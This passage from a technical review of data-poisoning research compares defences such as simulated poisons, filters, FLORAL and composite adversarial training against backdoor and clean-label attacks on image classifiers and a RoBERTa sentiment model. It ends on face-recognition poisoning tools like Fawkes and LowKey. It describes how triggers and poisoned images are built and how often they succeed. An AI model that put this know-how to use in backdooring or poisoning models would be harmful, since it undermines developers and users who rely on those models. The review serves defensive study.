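3. Alter the images in the poison group, within a budget ε, so that training on them would push the model towards that false label. This takes five optimisation steps against the current model.
4. Put the two groups back together, all with their original labels, and update the model on the whole batch.

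A real attacker might use about 250 optimisation steps, but has to compute the poison on a substitute for the developer's model. The defender has the actual model at its current stage of training, which makes the simulated attack stronger. The simulation used five steps as a compromise between attack strength and time.

The defence also uses substitute targets, because the defender doesn't know the real one. A defender who knew it could work out the poison's effect and cancel it. Without that knowledge, any training image may have to serve as the substitute.

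Geiping and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features to see what the defence changed. In an undefended network, the altered images gathered around the target image, causing the network to assign it to their class. In a defended network, they no longer gathered there, and the network gave any that came close the target's class instead of their own label. In the example, the defended network classifies an altered airplane as a frog, which does little harm, and still classifies the real frog correctly.

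### Success rates before and after

The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker typically altered 500 training images (1%) by up to 16/255 per pixel, twice the limit in Tao and colleagues' availability experiments. The developer trained a new network, fine-tuned all layers of an existing one, or retrained only its last layer (transfer learning).

Geiping and colleagues ran most attacks in 20 trials with randomly chosen targets.

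| Attack | Training | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 8.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, variant | Transfer | 95% | 0% | 5% |
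| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.59% | 24.78% | 3.32% |

Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope are feature-collision attacks, and MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. The last column matters most in practice, because a developer can't know which attack to expect. Training on simulated gradient-matching poisons protected models against quite different attacks, sometimes better than training on simulations of the attack actually used.

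The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. With no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The MetaPoison result is even weaker evidence, because it used ready-made poisoned datasets that nobody had adapted to the defence. It also covered only ten targets, so 10% probably means a single success. Against another attack, Convex Polytope, the defence only reduced the success rate from 90% to 40%.

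Poison computed on an ordinary network tends to fail against a defended one, but that is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Where possible, Geiping and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the developer's architecture, training settings and defence, and let them craft the poison on a defended network of their own. In fine-tuning and transfer learning, the attacker also had an exact copy of the defended network that the developer started from. The attacker couldn't see random details of the developer's training, such as the order of the batches.

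The researchers also tried running the defence's simulation while crafting the poison, but this made the poison weaker. These are serious tests, although the same people designed both the defence and the attacks on it. Outsiders have often broken defences that their inventors thought were sound, as Tramèr and colleagues did with defences against evasion.

When Geiping and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the training set from 1% towards 10%, gradient matching succeeded more often against the defended model. The success rate grew roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the poison raised it by about the same amount. At 10%, the attacker has altered all 5,000 images in one class to change how the model classifies a single photograph. Even then, the defence noticeably lowered the success rate.

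### The price, and when filtering is better

The table compares defences against Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, with 1% of the data poisoned. In the rows for simulated poisons, the simulation also uses Bullseye Polytope.

| Defence | Attack success | Natural accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
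| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Adversarial training, ε = 16 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.78% | 8 min |
| Deep k-NN filter | 75% | 91.94% | 3 h 29 min |
| Activation Clustering filter | 0% | 91.34% | 7 min |
| Spectral Signatures filter | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |

Ordinary adversarial training stops this attack but lowers accuracy by at least 14 points, compared with about 3 for simulated poisons. The difference between 5% and 10% attack success is one trial. Simulated poisons need a high s, since the attack still worked most of the time at milder settings. Simulating gradient matching instead gave a better result than any of these, with no successful attacks and 90.34% accuracy.

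But two of the filters, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, beat every form of adversarial training here. Activation Clustering groups the training images by their internal activations. Spectral Signatures looks for images that stand out along the direction in which the features vary most. Both stopped the attack completely, with almost no added time or loss of accuracy.

Geiping and colleagues knowingly chose a setting that suits filters. The network's features are fixed, and hundreds of poisoned images cluster around one target, where they are easy to find. They also gave Spectral Signatures and Deep k-NN the exact number of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know.

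A developer who retrains only the last layer of a trusted network, and expects a small share of poison, should probably filter the data first. But when networks were trained from scratch, simulated poisons gave much stronger protection than the filters. Filters also work poorly when much of the data is poisoned, and an attacker who knows how a filter scores images can craft poison with a normal score.

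Newer work also suggests caution about filters. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes Deep k-NN as a strong baseline for clean-label attacks, which seems inconsistent with the 75% success rate in the table. Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space, so it relies on correct labels. Filters that ignore labels avoid this weakness but are often imprecise. *SAGE* cites tests by Zeng and colleagues in which none of five filtering criteria isolated clean CIFAR-10 images precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

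Differentially private training, which Vassilev and colleagues suggest for targeted poisoning, did badly. It caps the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them. With less noise than in the table, the attack succeeded every time. Geiping and colleagues capped the gradient for a whole batch. Capping it for each example might protect better but would be slower. Attackers who know the noise level can adapt to this defence too, by adding similar noise while crafting the poison. Even a simple version of this worked in *Witches' Brew*.

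Training from scratch with simulated gradient matching took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, and reduced natural accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. A developer who retrains every night would need 16 times as much computation. But some of the protection lasts through later training without the defence. When Geiping and colleagues used the defence only for the original network and then retrained its last layer normally on poisoned data, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. The developer could therefore train with the defence once and reuse the network, but the protection would be somewhat weaker.

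Other researchers have compared this defence with their own methods, so their tests aren't quite neutral. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* that it takes too much computation even for medium-sized datasets and is ineffective against larger numbers of poisons. Their own defence exploits the fragility of targeted poisons. Each poisoned image has to produce a particular gradient or set of features, and a small further change can stop it from doing so. After about five passes through the data, they add to every image the largest noise that barely changes the model's output, plus some fresh random noise at each pass.

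*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adds noise to all the training images and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. With a small amount of noise, the Bullseye Polytope attack's success rate in transfer learning fell from 100% to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy stayed at about 93%.

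Hong and colleagues report that their method reduced attack success at least as much as six earlier defences, including simulated poisons, and lost less accuracy. It can also provide a mathematical guarantee, but this requires training many models, and Hong and colleagues trained 10,000. In practice, a single training run on the cleaned images was often enough to stop the attacks. The developer still has to trust the diffusion model, which someone else has usually trained on their own data.

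### Noise patches and a logo

Visible triggers change a few pixels a lot instead of many pixels a little. Geiping and colleagues placed a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class. They then added the patch to 1,000 test images to see how often the model assigned them to that class. They tested two patches, a checkerboard of random noise and a tiny Firefox logo.

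To simulate this attack, the defender pastes patches onto training images too. The researchers tried several kinds.

| Defence | Success of noise trigger | Success of logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% |
| Spectral Signatures | 68.62% | 83.93% |
| Activation Clustering | 79.72% | 86.84% |
| Differentially private training | 50.24% | 94.40% |
| Small noise patches | 29.77% | 66.06% |
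| Large noise patches | 33.87% | 54.45% |
| Patches optimised to do the most harm | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% |

Training on noise patches worked quite well against the noise trigger but not against the logo. To resist the noise trigger, the model only has to learn to ignore random speckle, which looks nothing like the content of a photograph. Learning this doesn't help against a logo, which has edges, shapes and areas of colour much like those the model needs to recognise an airplane.

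Pieces of other photographs have the same kind of content as the logo. The defender cut out squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of an image, and pasted them onto other images at random. Unlike the original algorithm, the defender also changed the labels to reflect the mixture. This procedure is identical to CutMix, an existing method for improving image classifiers. Training still took about 17 minutes, and accuracy fell by about half a point at most.

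The optimised patches took about six hours and hardly helped, even though adversarial training is based on searching for the worst case. Geiping and colleagues suspect that they optimised for the wrong objective, or should have optimised the patch's position and shape too. The two filters that had stopped Bullseye Polytope also failed completely here. Even with the best defence, the model gave a quarter of the triggered images the attacker's label. Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training helps against backdoors in general.

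### When the labels are false

This defence mostly returns simulated poisons and targets to the batch with their original labels, so it relies on those labels being correct, as ordinary adversarial training does.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, designed a defence called FLORAL for attackers who flip labels and leave the inputs alone. It uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The SVM classifies a new input x by comparing it with the training examples:

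> f(x) = sign( Σ λⱼ yⱼ k(x, xⱼ) + b )

Here yⱼ is the label of training example xⱼ, either +1 or −1, and k measures how similar two inputs are. The constant b shifts the boundary. The weight λⱼ, between 0 and a fixed maximum C, is the influence of example j. It is zero for many examples and large for those that determine the boundary.

Bal and colleagues used the weights to choose which labels a simulated attacker would flip. They set this up as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They rejected the min–max formula, in which the attacker would flip the labels that raise the loss most, because it would choose examples far from the boundary, where false labels are easy to spot.

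In each round, the simulated attacker is given the model's current weights. It takes the B examples with the largest weights, chooses k of them at random and flips their labels. The model then takes a training step on the flipped labels, which updates the weights for the next round. In the experiments, B was twice k. The researchers proved that with small enough steps this process converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy on poisoned data.

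The defender deliberately trains on false labels, but different labels are false in each round, so the boundary can't depend too heavily on a few examples. With only two classes, flipping a label that the real attacker has already flipped also makes it correct again. On a small artificial dataset called Moon, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels in this way.

Bal and colleagues tested how well the method and several others could tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images at the end of training. Curie is the filter that Laishram and Phoha designed for SVMs.

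| Training labels flipped | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Plain SVM | Curie | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 5% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |

With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, ordinary adversarial training made the network worse, probably because the altered copies of mislabelled digits kept their false labels. The damage seems to happen late in training, since the same networks had earlier peaked at 98.9% and 98.2% accuracy. A developer could have stopped training at those peaks, but would have needed correctly labelled test data to identify them.

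The pattern isn't universal. On Moon with 20% of labels flipped, the adversarially trained network scored 85.3% and the ordinary one 78.7%.

FLORAL did best in most of these tests, but its lead over Curie was small. The attack on the digits also favoured FLORAL, because it chose labels by the same rule that FLORAL simulates. Results were more mixed under other attacks. When an attack called alfa flipped 10% of the labels in Moon, FLORAL scored 90.2%, while a method that relabels examples to match their neighbours scored 95.4%. On clean data, however, that method scored only 88.1%, compared with FLORAL's 96.6%.

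The most impressive comparison used IMDB film reviews, with 40% of the training labels flipped. RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues fine-tuned on those labels, classified 77.2% of test reviews correctly. FLORAL, using RoBERTa's internal features as inputs, scored 86.4%. But a plain SVM on the same features scored 85.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from switching to an SVM and only 0.6 points from the adversarial training. It is unclear from the paper whether the RoBERTa that supplied the features was trained on clean labels. If it was, the comparison favours both SVM methods.

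All these tests had only two classes, and nobody outside the team seems to have re-tested FLORAL yet. FLORAL also assumes that the inputs are genuine, and it still needs most of the labels to be right.

Filtering discards more clean data when an attack targets the labels. *FLIP*, an earlier attack, plants a backdoor by changing only labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing training labels, tested a filter called SPECTRE against it on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE reduced the attack's success rate to about 1% and kept accuracy near 91%, but it deleted 10,000 images, a fifth of every class, and 8,555 of them were clean. *SAGE* starts from a small set of verified examples, so the developer doesn't have to trust every label.

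## Backdoors: why adversarial training helps in some experiments and harms in others

Published results on adversarial training and backdoors seem to contradict each other. In one experiment on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. In another, with the same dataset and perturbation budget, it raised the rate from 17.2% to 67.2%.

The results differ mostly because of the trigger and whether the defender's altered examples can disturb it. Labels also matter, because a backdoor planted with false labels usually works almost every time against an undefended model, so adversarial training can do little to make it worse.

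### Small patches on correctly labelled images

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. They poisoned 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, by adding a patch to the bottom-right corner and leaving the labels unchanged. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They then added the patch to test images and counted how often each network assigned them to that class.

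| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues deliberately weakened their attack by leaving out a step used in earlier clean-label backdoors, in which a second network made the trigger easier to learn. On ImageNet, the attack hardly worked against standard training, but it succeeded about two-thirds of the time against the adversarially trained network.

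The effect persisted when the attack was harder to notice. With the patch on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single altered pixel, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. A different defence against adversarial examples, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, also raised the attack's success rate, from 81.8% to 100% with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

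Weng and colleagues explain this with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer. The adversarially trained network relied more on large, recognisable shapes. Adversarial training discourages the use of faint patterns, as it did with the weak features of cats and dogs, so the network depends more on features that small changes can't erase, such as a patch that appears only in one class.

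One of their triggers set the blue channel to zero in a small square. People barely notice this change, yet adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The size of the change matters for adversarial training, not whether people can see it. Reducing a pixel's blue value from 200 to zero is a change of 200, and the defence allowed changes of only 8.

### Doubts about the explanation

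In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), reviewers mostly accepted that the effect was real but wanted better evidence for its cause. One objected that the explanation relied on a single image example. Another noted that the experiments compared only networks with almost no robustness and fully trained robust ones, so they couldn't show a steady trade-off.

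A third reviewer pointed out that 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set is a lot to poison, since it is half of the attacker's class, and asked what 5% meant on ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that always appear with the correct class.

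Some of the paper's results support the narrower claim. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth a network's internal features gave it no robustness to adversarial examples, yet the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. On MNIST, a network with both these layers and adversarial training was almost as robust as one with adversarial training alone (90.6% against 93.4%), but the backdoor worked on it only 20.8% of the time. Robustness to adversarial examples therefore doesn't by itself determine vulnerability to backdoors.

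The damage that adversarial training does to filtering is easier to establish. Weng and colleagues applied Spectral Signatures to the clean-label patches on CIFAR-10, and even told the filter which class the attacker had targeted. Of the images it removed, 50.1% were poisoned when 50% of that class carried the patch, 10.6% when 10% did, and 5.2% when 5% did, so removing images from the class at random would have worked about as well.

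### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model could assign any combination of labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

They proved that if this capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no backdoor can meet their definition of success. If it is at least one, an attacker with enough poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model that fits its training data perfectly. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of a large dataset.

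Suppose ear shape, x₁, is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a corner pixel, x₂, is 0 in every real photograph. The classifier computes this score and answers "cat" if it is positive:

> score = x₁ + w × x₂

The spare capacity is the freedom to choose any weight w, which doesn't affect real photographs because their x₂ is always 0. An attacker adds photographs of dogs with x₂ = 1 and the false label "cat". If w is 2, a dog with the trigger scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the classifier fits the poisoned examples and still classifies every real photograph correctly.

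Adversarial training limits w. Suppose the defender trains against changes of up to 0.2 in each feature. A real dog must count as a dog when x₁ rises to −0.8 and x₂ to 0.2, so w must be below 4. A poisoned dog must count as a cat when x₁ falls to −1.2 and x₂ to 0.8, so w must be above 1.5. A weight of 2 satisfies both conditions, so the backdoor survives.

With a budget of 0.4, w would have to be below 1.5 for the real dogs and above 2.33 for the poisoned ones, which is impossible. In this example, any budget above one third makes these two requirements incompatible, even though the trigger has size 1. If there are many more real photographs than poisoned ones, training will favour the real ones.

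Manoj and Blum use the same kind of conflict to detect poison. They prove that, with enough data, a defender can either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or tell from a high adversarial loss that something is wrong with the training set. The proof assumes that the defender knows which triggers are possible and can find the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss.

They tested the idea on MNIST by drawing a faint X in the top-left corner of some digits and labelling them all as zeros. The X changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same limit the defender used in adversarial training.

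| Poisoned share of training set | Attack success, standard training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% |

The last column gives the percentage of training images for which the network's prediction did not match the label. It is always two or three points higher than the percentage of images that were poisoned. The network seems to have classified the poisoned digits by their real shapes, which counts as an error because their labels were false. With standard training, the error stayed at 1% throughout, so a developer would have seen nothing unusual.

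The results were similar whichever of the ten digits the attacker chose as the false label. But the defender's budget was large enough to cover the trigger, and a real developer couldn't be sure of that. The rise in training error that warns of poisoning also depends on false labels. If the attacker had drawn the X only on real zeros, the network could have fitted every label without learning the trigger, and the error wouldn't have needed to rise.

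### Changing pixels or moving them

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the size and the type of perturbation allowed in adversarial training. They first placed a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all correctly labelled and from the attacker's target class.

Pixel-wise adversarial training, the usual kind, lets each pixel's value change by up to ε. At ε = 12/255, natural accuracy was about 80% and the attack still succeeded every time. At 16/255, attack success fell to nearly zero, but accuracy fell to about 70%. Raising ε up to 12/255 made the backdoor stronger, as Weng and colleagues would predict, but the reversal at 16/255 means the relationship isn't a steady trade-off.

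It is unclear why the larger budget worked. If the checkerboard was black and white, it changed many pixels by far more than 16, so the defence can't simply have erased it. The cat-and-dog example shows that a budget can work without matching the trigger's full size, but Gao and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their result.

Spatial adversarial training was much more effective against the patch. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, searching for the distortion that raises the model's loss most. With the smallest budget tested, attack success fell from 100% on an undefended network to 3.03%, and accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the distortion breaks up the patch. For example, a shift of half a pixel can blur a fine checkerboard into grey, whereas changing a black pixel's value by 12 leaves it almost black.

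Whole-image triggers gave the opposite result. In one attack, Gao and colleagues overlaid a faint, full-size picture of Hello Kitty on 5% of the training images and gave those images false labels. Pixel-wise training with a budget of only 4/255 reduced attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%, with an accuracy of 87.17%. Spatial training couldn't remove this backdoor even with a fairly large budget.

This is probably because a picture spread over the whole image is still there after a small shift, but changes each pixel only a little. At 10% opacity, it can change a pixel by at most 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 4 is too small to cover the largest of these changes, but it was enough to stop the network relying on the picture.

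Random changes were much less effective than changes chosen to do the most damage. Random distortions gave about the same accuracy as spatial training but left the patch with a success rate of 44.98%. Random noise left the Hello Kitty trigger with a success rate of 56.86%.

Gao and colleagues extended these tests in a journal version in 2023. Spatial training also worked against most patches with false labels, but it needed a larger budget and failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Pixel-wise training stopped a faint ripple across the image only at a budget of 12/255, where accuracy fell to about 78%. They also tested CutMix, which pastes pieces of photographs onto one another. It weakened patches with correct labels but protected poorly against patches with false labels.

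### Combining the two kinds of change

A developer usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed composite adversarial training, which distorts each image, adds pixel-wise changes, and then trains the network on the result with the original label. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, the budget for the pixel-wise changes was only 2/255.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, composite training |
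|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | 100% | 2.60% |
| 2-by-2 checkerboard | 100% | 1.83% |
| 2-by-2 random patch | 98.54% | 1.40% |
| Marks in four corners, correct labels | 88.64% | 0.18% |
| Faint Hello Kitty | 98.47% | 3.74% |
| Faint random pattern | 100% | 5.48% |
| Smooth warping of the image | 95.04% | 1.82% |
| **Average** | **97.24%** | **2.44%** |

The poisoned images in the table had false labels, except those with corner marks. Composite training lowered average natural accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. A method that repairs the network after training kept 88.20% accuracy and reduced attack success to 7.77%, but unlike composite training, it required some images known to be clean.

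Average accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, from 75.89% to 56.18%. The faint random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time. A developer who thinks backdoors are unlikely may not want to lose a quarter of the model's correct answers to prevent them.

Gao and colleagues later recovered one or two points of accuracy by replacing 10% of each adversarial change with a random one. When they replaced 40%, the defence usually stopped working. In the journal version, composite training reduced attack success below 10% for almost every trigger, but not for the ripple. Composite training also left some of the backdoor in place when the attacker put a patch on 5% or 10% of the training images.

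They also tried an adaptive attack on pixel-wise training. This attack prepares the network with small changes to correctly labelled images and shows the trigger only after training. Its success rate never exceeded 2.79% against a defence budget of 8/255. But it reached only 48.68% even against standard training, while the plain patch of Weng and colleagues succeeded 99.9% of the time against the same defence budget. An attacker who knew about the defence could have used a patch instead. The adaptive attack's failure is therefore weak evidence for pixel-wise training, and even weaker evidence for composite training, which the attack didn't target.

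### Comparing like with like

One of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked what adversarial training does to backdoors with false labels. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) answered this for pixel-wise training in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where they tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10 with a defence budget of 8/255.

Four of the triggers, mostly fixed patches, still succeeded at least 99.83% of the time. One of these four used correct labels, and the rest used false ones. The remaining three triggers made faint changes across the whole image and succeeded between 3.37% and 7.57% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found the same division.

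The table compares experiments on CIFAR-10 that used pixel-wise adversarial training.

| Source | Trigger | Labels | Poisoned share | Defence budget | Success, standard training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Patch | Correct | 5% | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | Patch | Correct | 1% | 8/255 | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Correct | 0.5% | 12/255 | 100% | 100% |
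| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Correct | 0.5% | 16/255 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Patch | False | 10% | 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Faint picture | False | 5% | 4/255 | 98.47% | 4.56% |

The results under adversarial training largely agree when the type of trigger is the same and the budget is similar. Budgets of 8/255 and 12/255 don't stop a patch trigger, whether the labels are correct or false, while even 4/255 stops a trigger that is a faint picture. Adversarial training looks harmful only where the backdoor was weak without it, as in the clean-label attacks of Weng and colleagues.

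The results for standard training agree less well. Weng and colleagues got a success rate of 15.2% with 1% of the images poisoned, while Gao and colleagues report 100%, apparently with only 0.5% poisoned. Both used 3-by-3 patches and correct labels. Differences in the patches, networks and target classes may explain this gap, but it means that the harm done by adversarial training could depend heavily on details of the attack.

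The two MNIST experiments both used a defence budget of 0.3 and poisoned 5% of the images. Manoj and Blum used false labels and kept their X within the budget, whereas Weng and colleagues used correct labels and limited the area of their patch without stating a limit on how far it changed each pixel. Whether the trigger stays within the budget probably accounts for most of the difference in results, but testing this would require changing one factor at a time.

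The amount of poison also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger found that pixel-wise training does resist patches when only a small share of the data is poisoned. This seems inconsistent with the high attack success rates that Weng and Gao got with 1% or less. One possible reason for the difference is that most of Zhao and Wressnegger's poison had false labels. A dog with a patch and the label "cat" still looks like a dog, so the network has to learn to let the patch override the dog's real features. When the label is correct, the patch and the real features both predict it.

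These experiments suggest that adding adversarial examples helps when the examples reproduce the trigger's effect on the network or disturb the trigger, and their labels break its link to the attacker's class. If the permitted changes can imitate the trigger, the network trains on correctly labelled images from every class that contain something like it, and learns that the trigger doesn't indicate any particular class. If the changes can erase the trigger from the poisoned images, the network can't rely on it to classify them. If they can do neither, the trigger remains intact while other features become less reliable, and the network may use the trigger more.

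### Using the trigger's strength to find it

Zhao and Wressnegger use the patch's resistance to small changes to detect it. They train an ordinary network on all the data, including the poison. They then try to make the network misclassify each training image by changing its pixels by at most 2/255. This works on most clean images but usually fails on images with a patch, because the network relies so heavily on the patch that a small change elsewhere makes no difference.

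They discard the images that resist and train a new network adversarially on the rest, with perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images carrying a checkerboard-style patch, the filter kept 82% of the dataset, and only 0.13% of the kept images were poisoned. The filter did nothing against the faint picture, which was still on about 10% of the images it kept. Standard training on those images produced a backdoor that worked 99.95% of the time, but adversarial training reduced this to 2.59%.

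Across the seven triggers, attacks on models trained with the full method succeeded 3.00% of the time on average and 6.88% in the worst case. Average accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 83.42% for adversarial training without the filter. Four defences designed only for backdoors averaged between 88% and 92% accuracy, but each let at least one attack succeed more than half the time. The full method's average attack success rate was lower on road signs (1.29%) and on a reduced version of ImageNet (1.83%).

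Combining the filter with adversarial training gives about the same protection and accuracy as composite training did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, although the attacks and the amounts of poison differed. It also avoids computing two kinds of adversarial change at every training step. The filter doesn't need to be precise, because adversarial training can deal with the faint triggers it misses. To defeat both defences, an attacker would need a trigger fragile enough to pass a test at 2/255 but strong enough to survive training at 8/255.

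### Repairing a network that already has a backdoor

Adversarial examples can also help after training, even against patches. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, computed adversarial examples against networks that already had a backdoor, aiming for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. On CIFAR-10, an uninfected network spread its wrong answers almost evenly over the classes, but an infected one assigned more than 40% of the examples to the attacker's class.

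The adversarial examples also produced internal features similar to those of images with the trigger. Niu and colleagues think both activate the same parts of the network. Fine-tuning the network on these examples with their correct labels is therefore similar to training it on correctly labelled images of every class with the trigger added. The small changes don't have to look like a patch, as long as the network responds to them in the same way.

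This doesn't contradict the failures of pixel-wise training from scratch, where the poisoned images stay in the training set and keep teaching the network the trigger. Niu and colleagues repair the network with a small separate dataset, and repeatedly filter that dataset in case it contains poison as well. (Whether ordinary training on clean data would also erase a backdoor is a separate question.)

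Neural Cleanse, an earlier repair method, follows the same rule more directly. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network, adds it to images from all classes, and fine-tunes the network on them. Weng and colleagues found that this repair worked better after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complicated watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3% in a network with standard training, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The first network had learned the trigger from false labels and the second from correct ones, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference. But the reconstructed trigger was closer to the real one in the adversarially trained network, perhaps because that network had learned it as a clear, stable pattern.

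## Altered face photographs and recognition models trained later

In most of the experiments so far, the defender trained once on one dataset. A company that collects photographs of faces can keep them for years and train on them again whenever a better method appears, which makes face recognition a useful test of retraining as a defence. As with unlearnable data, the poisoner owns the data, and here is a social media user who alters photographs of their own face before posting them. The defender copies those photographs without permission to train a recognition model.

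The user wants a model trained on the altered photographs to fail on their real face, for example in footage from a security camera. This is clean-label poisoning, because the photographs are correctly labelled as that person. But the poisoning has to work on every future picture of the user, not just a single chosen image.

### How Fawkes and LowKey work

A large recognition system usually has two parts. A feature extractor, a network trained on many faces, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person get similar lists. A gallery stores these lists with people's names. To identify a new face, the system finds the closest list in the gallery and returns the name stored with it. The poisoned photographs are usually used to build the gallery, and the extractor may never have trained on the user's face.

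Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a free tool that exploits this design. It picks another person whose features are very different from the user's, and then changes each of the user's photographs to bring its features close to that person's:

> min over δ of distance( Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ) ), with the visible size of δ below ρ

Here x is the user's photograph, x_T is a photograph of the other person, Φ is the feature extractor, δ is the change, and ρ limits how different the picture may look to a human.

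Suppose the features are positions on a line, with Alice's real face at 0, Bob's at 3 and Alice's altered photographs at 10. The system has only the altered photographs of Alice, so when a security camera takes a picture of her, at 0, the closest match is Bob and the system misidentifies her as him. This works only if the gallery includes someone whose features are closer to Alice's real face than her altered photographs are. In one of the experiments, protection rose from 68% when the model could recognise only two people to more than 99% when it could recognise more than six.

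The user doesn't know which extractor the trainer has, so the change has to work on extractors other than the one used to compute it. Shan and colleagues made the changes work better on other extractors by computing them on an adversarially trained one. They altered 50 photographs of one co-author, uploaded them to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 unaltered ones. Changes computed on an ordinary extractor protected 100% of the test photographs from Microsoft's service, 34% from Amazon's and none from Face++. With the adversarially trained extractor, all three figures were 100%, so adversarial training helped the poisoner in this case.

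LowKey, a web service that appeared in January 2021, works on the same principle but computes its changes against several extractors at once.

### A trainer who uses the tool

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes at their strongest settings on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, the researchers altered the 70% of one celebrity's photographs that the trainer would collect and left everyone else's unaltered. They then counted how often the system misidentified that celebrity's remaining, unaltered photographs. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

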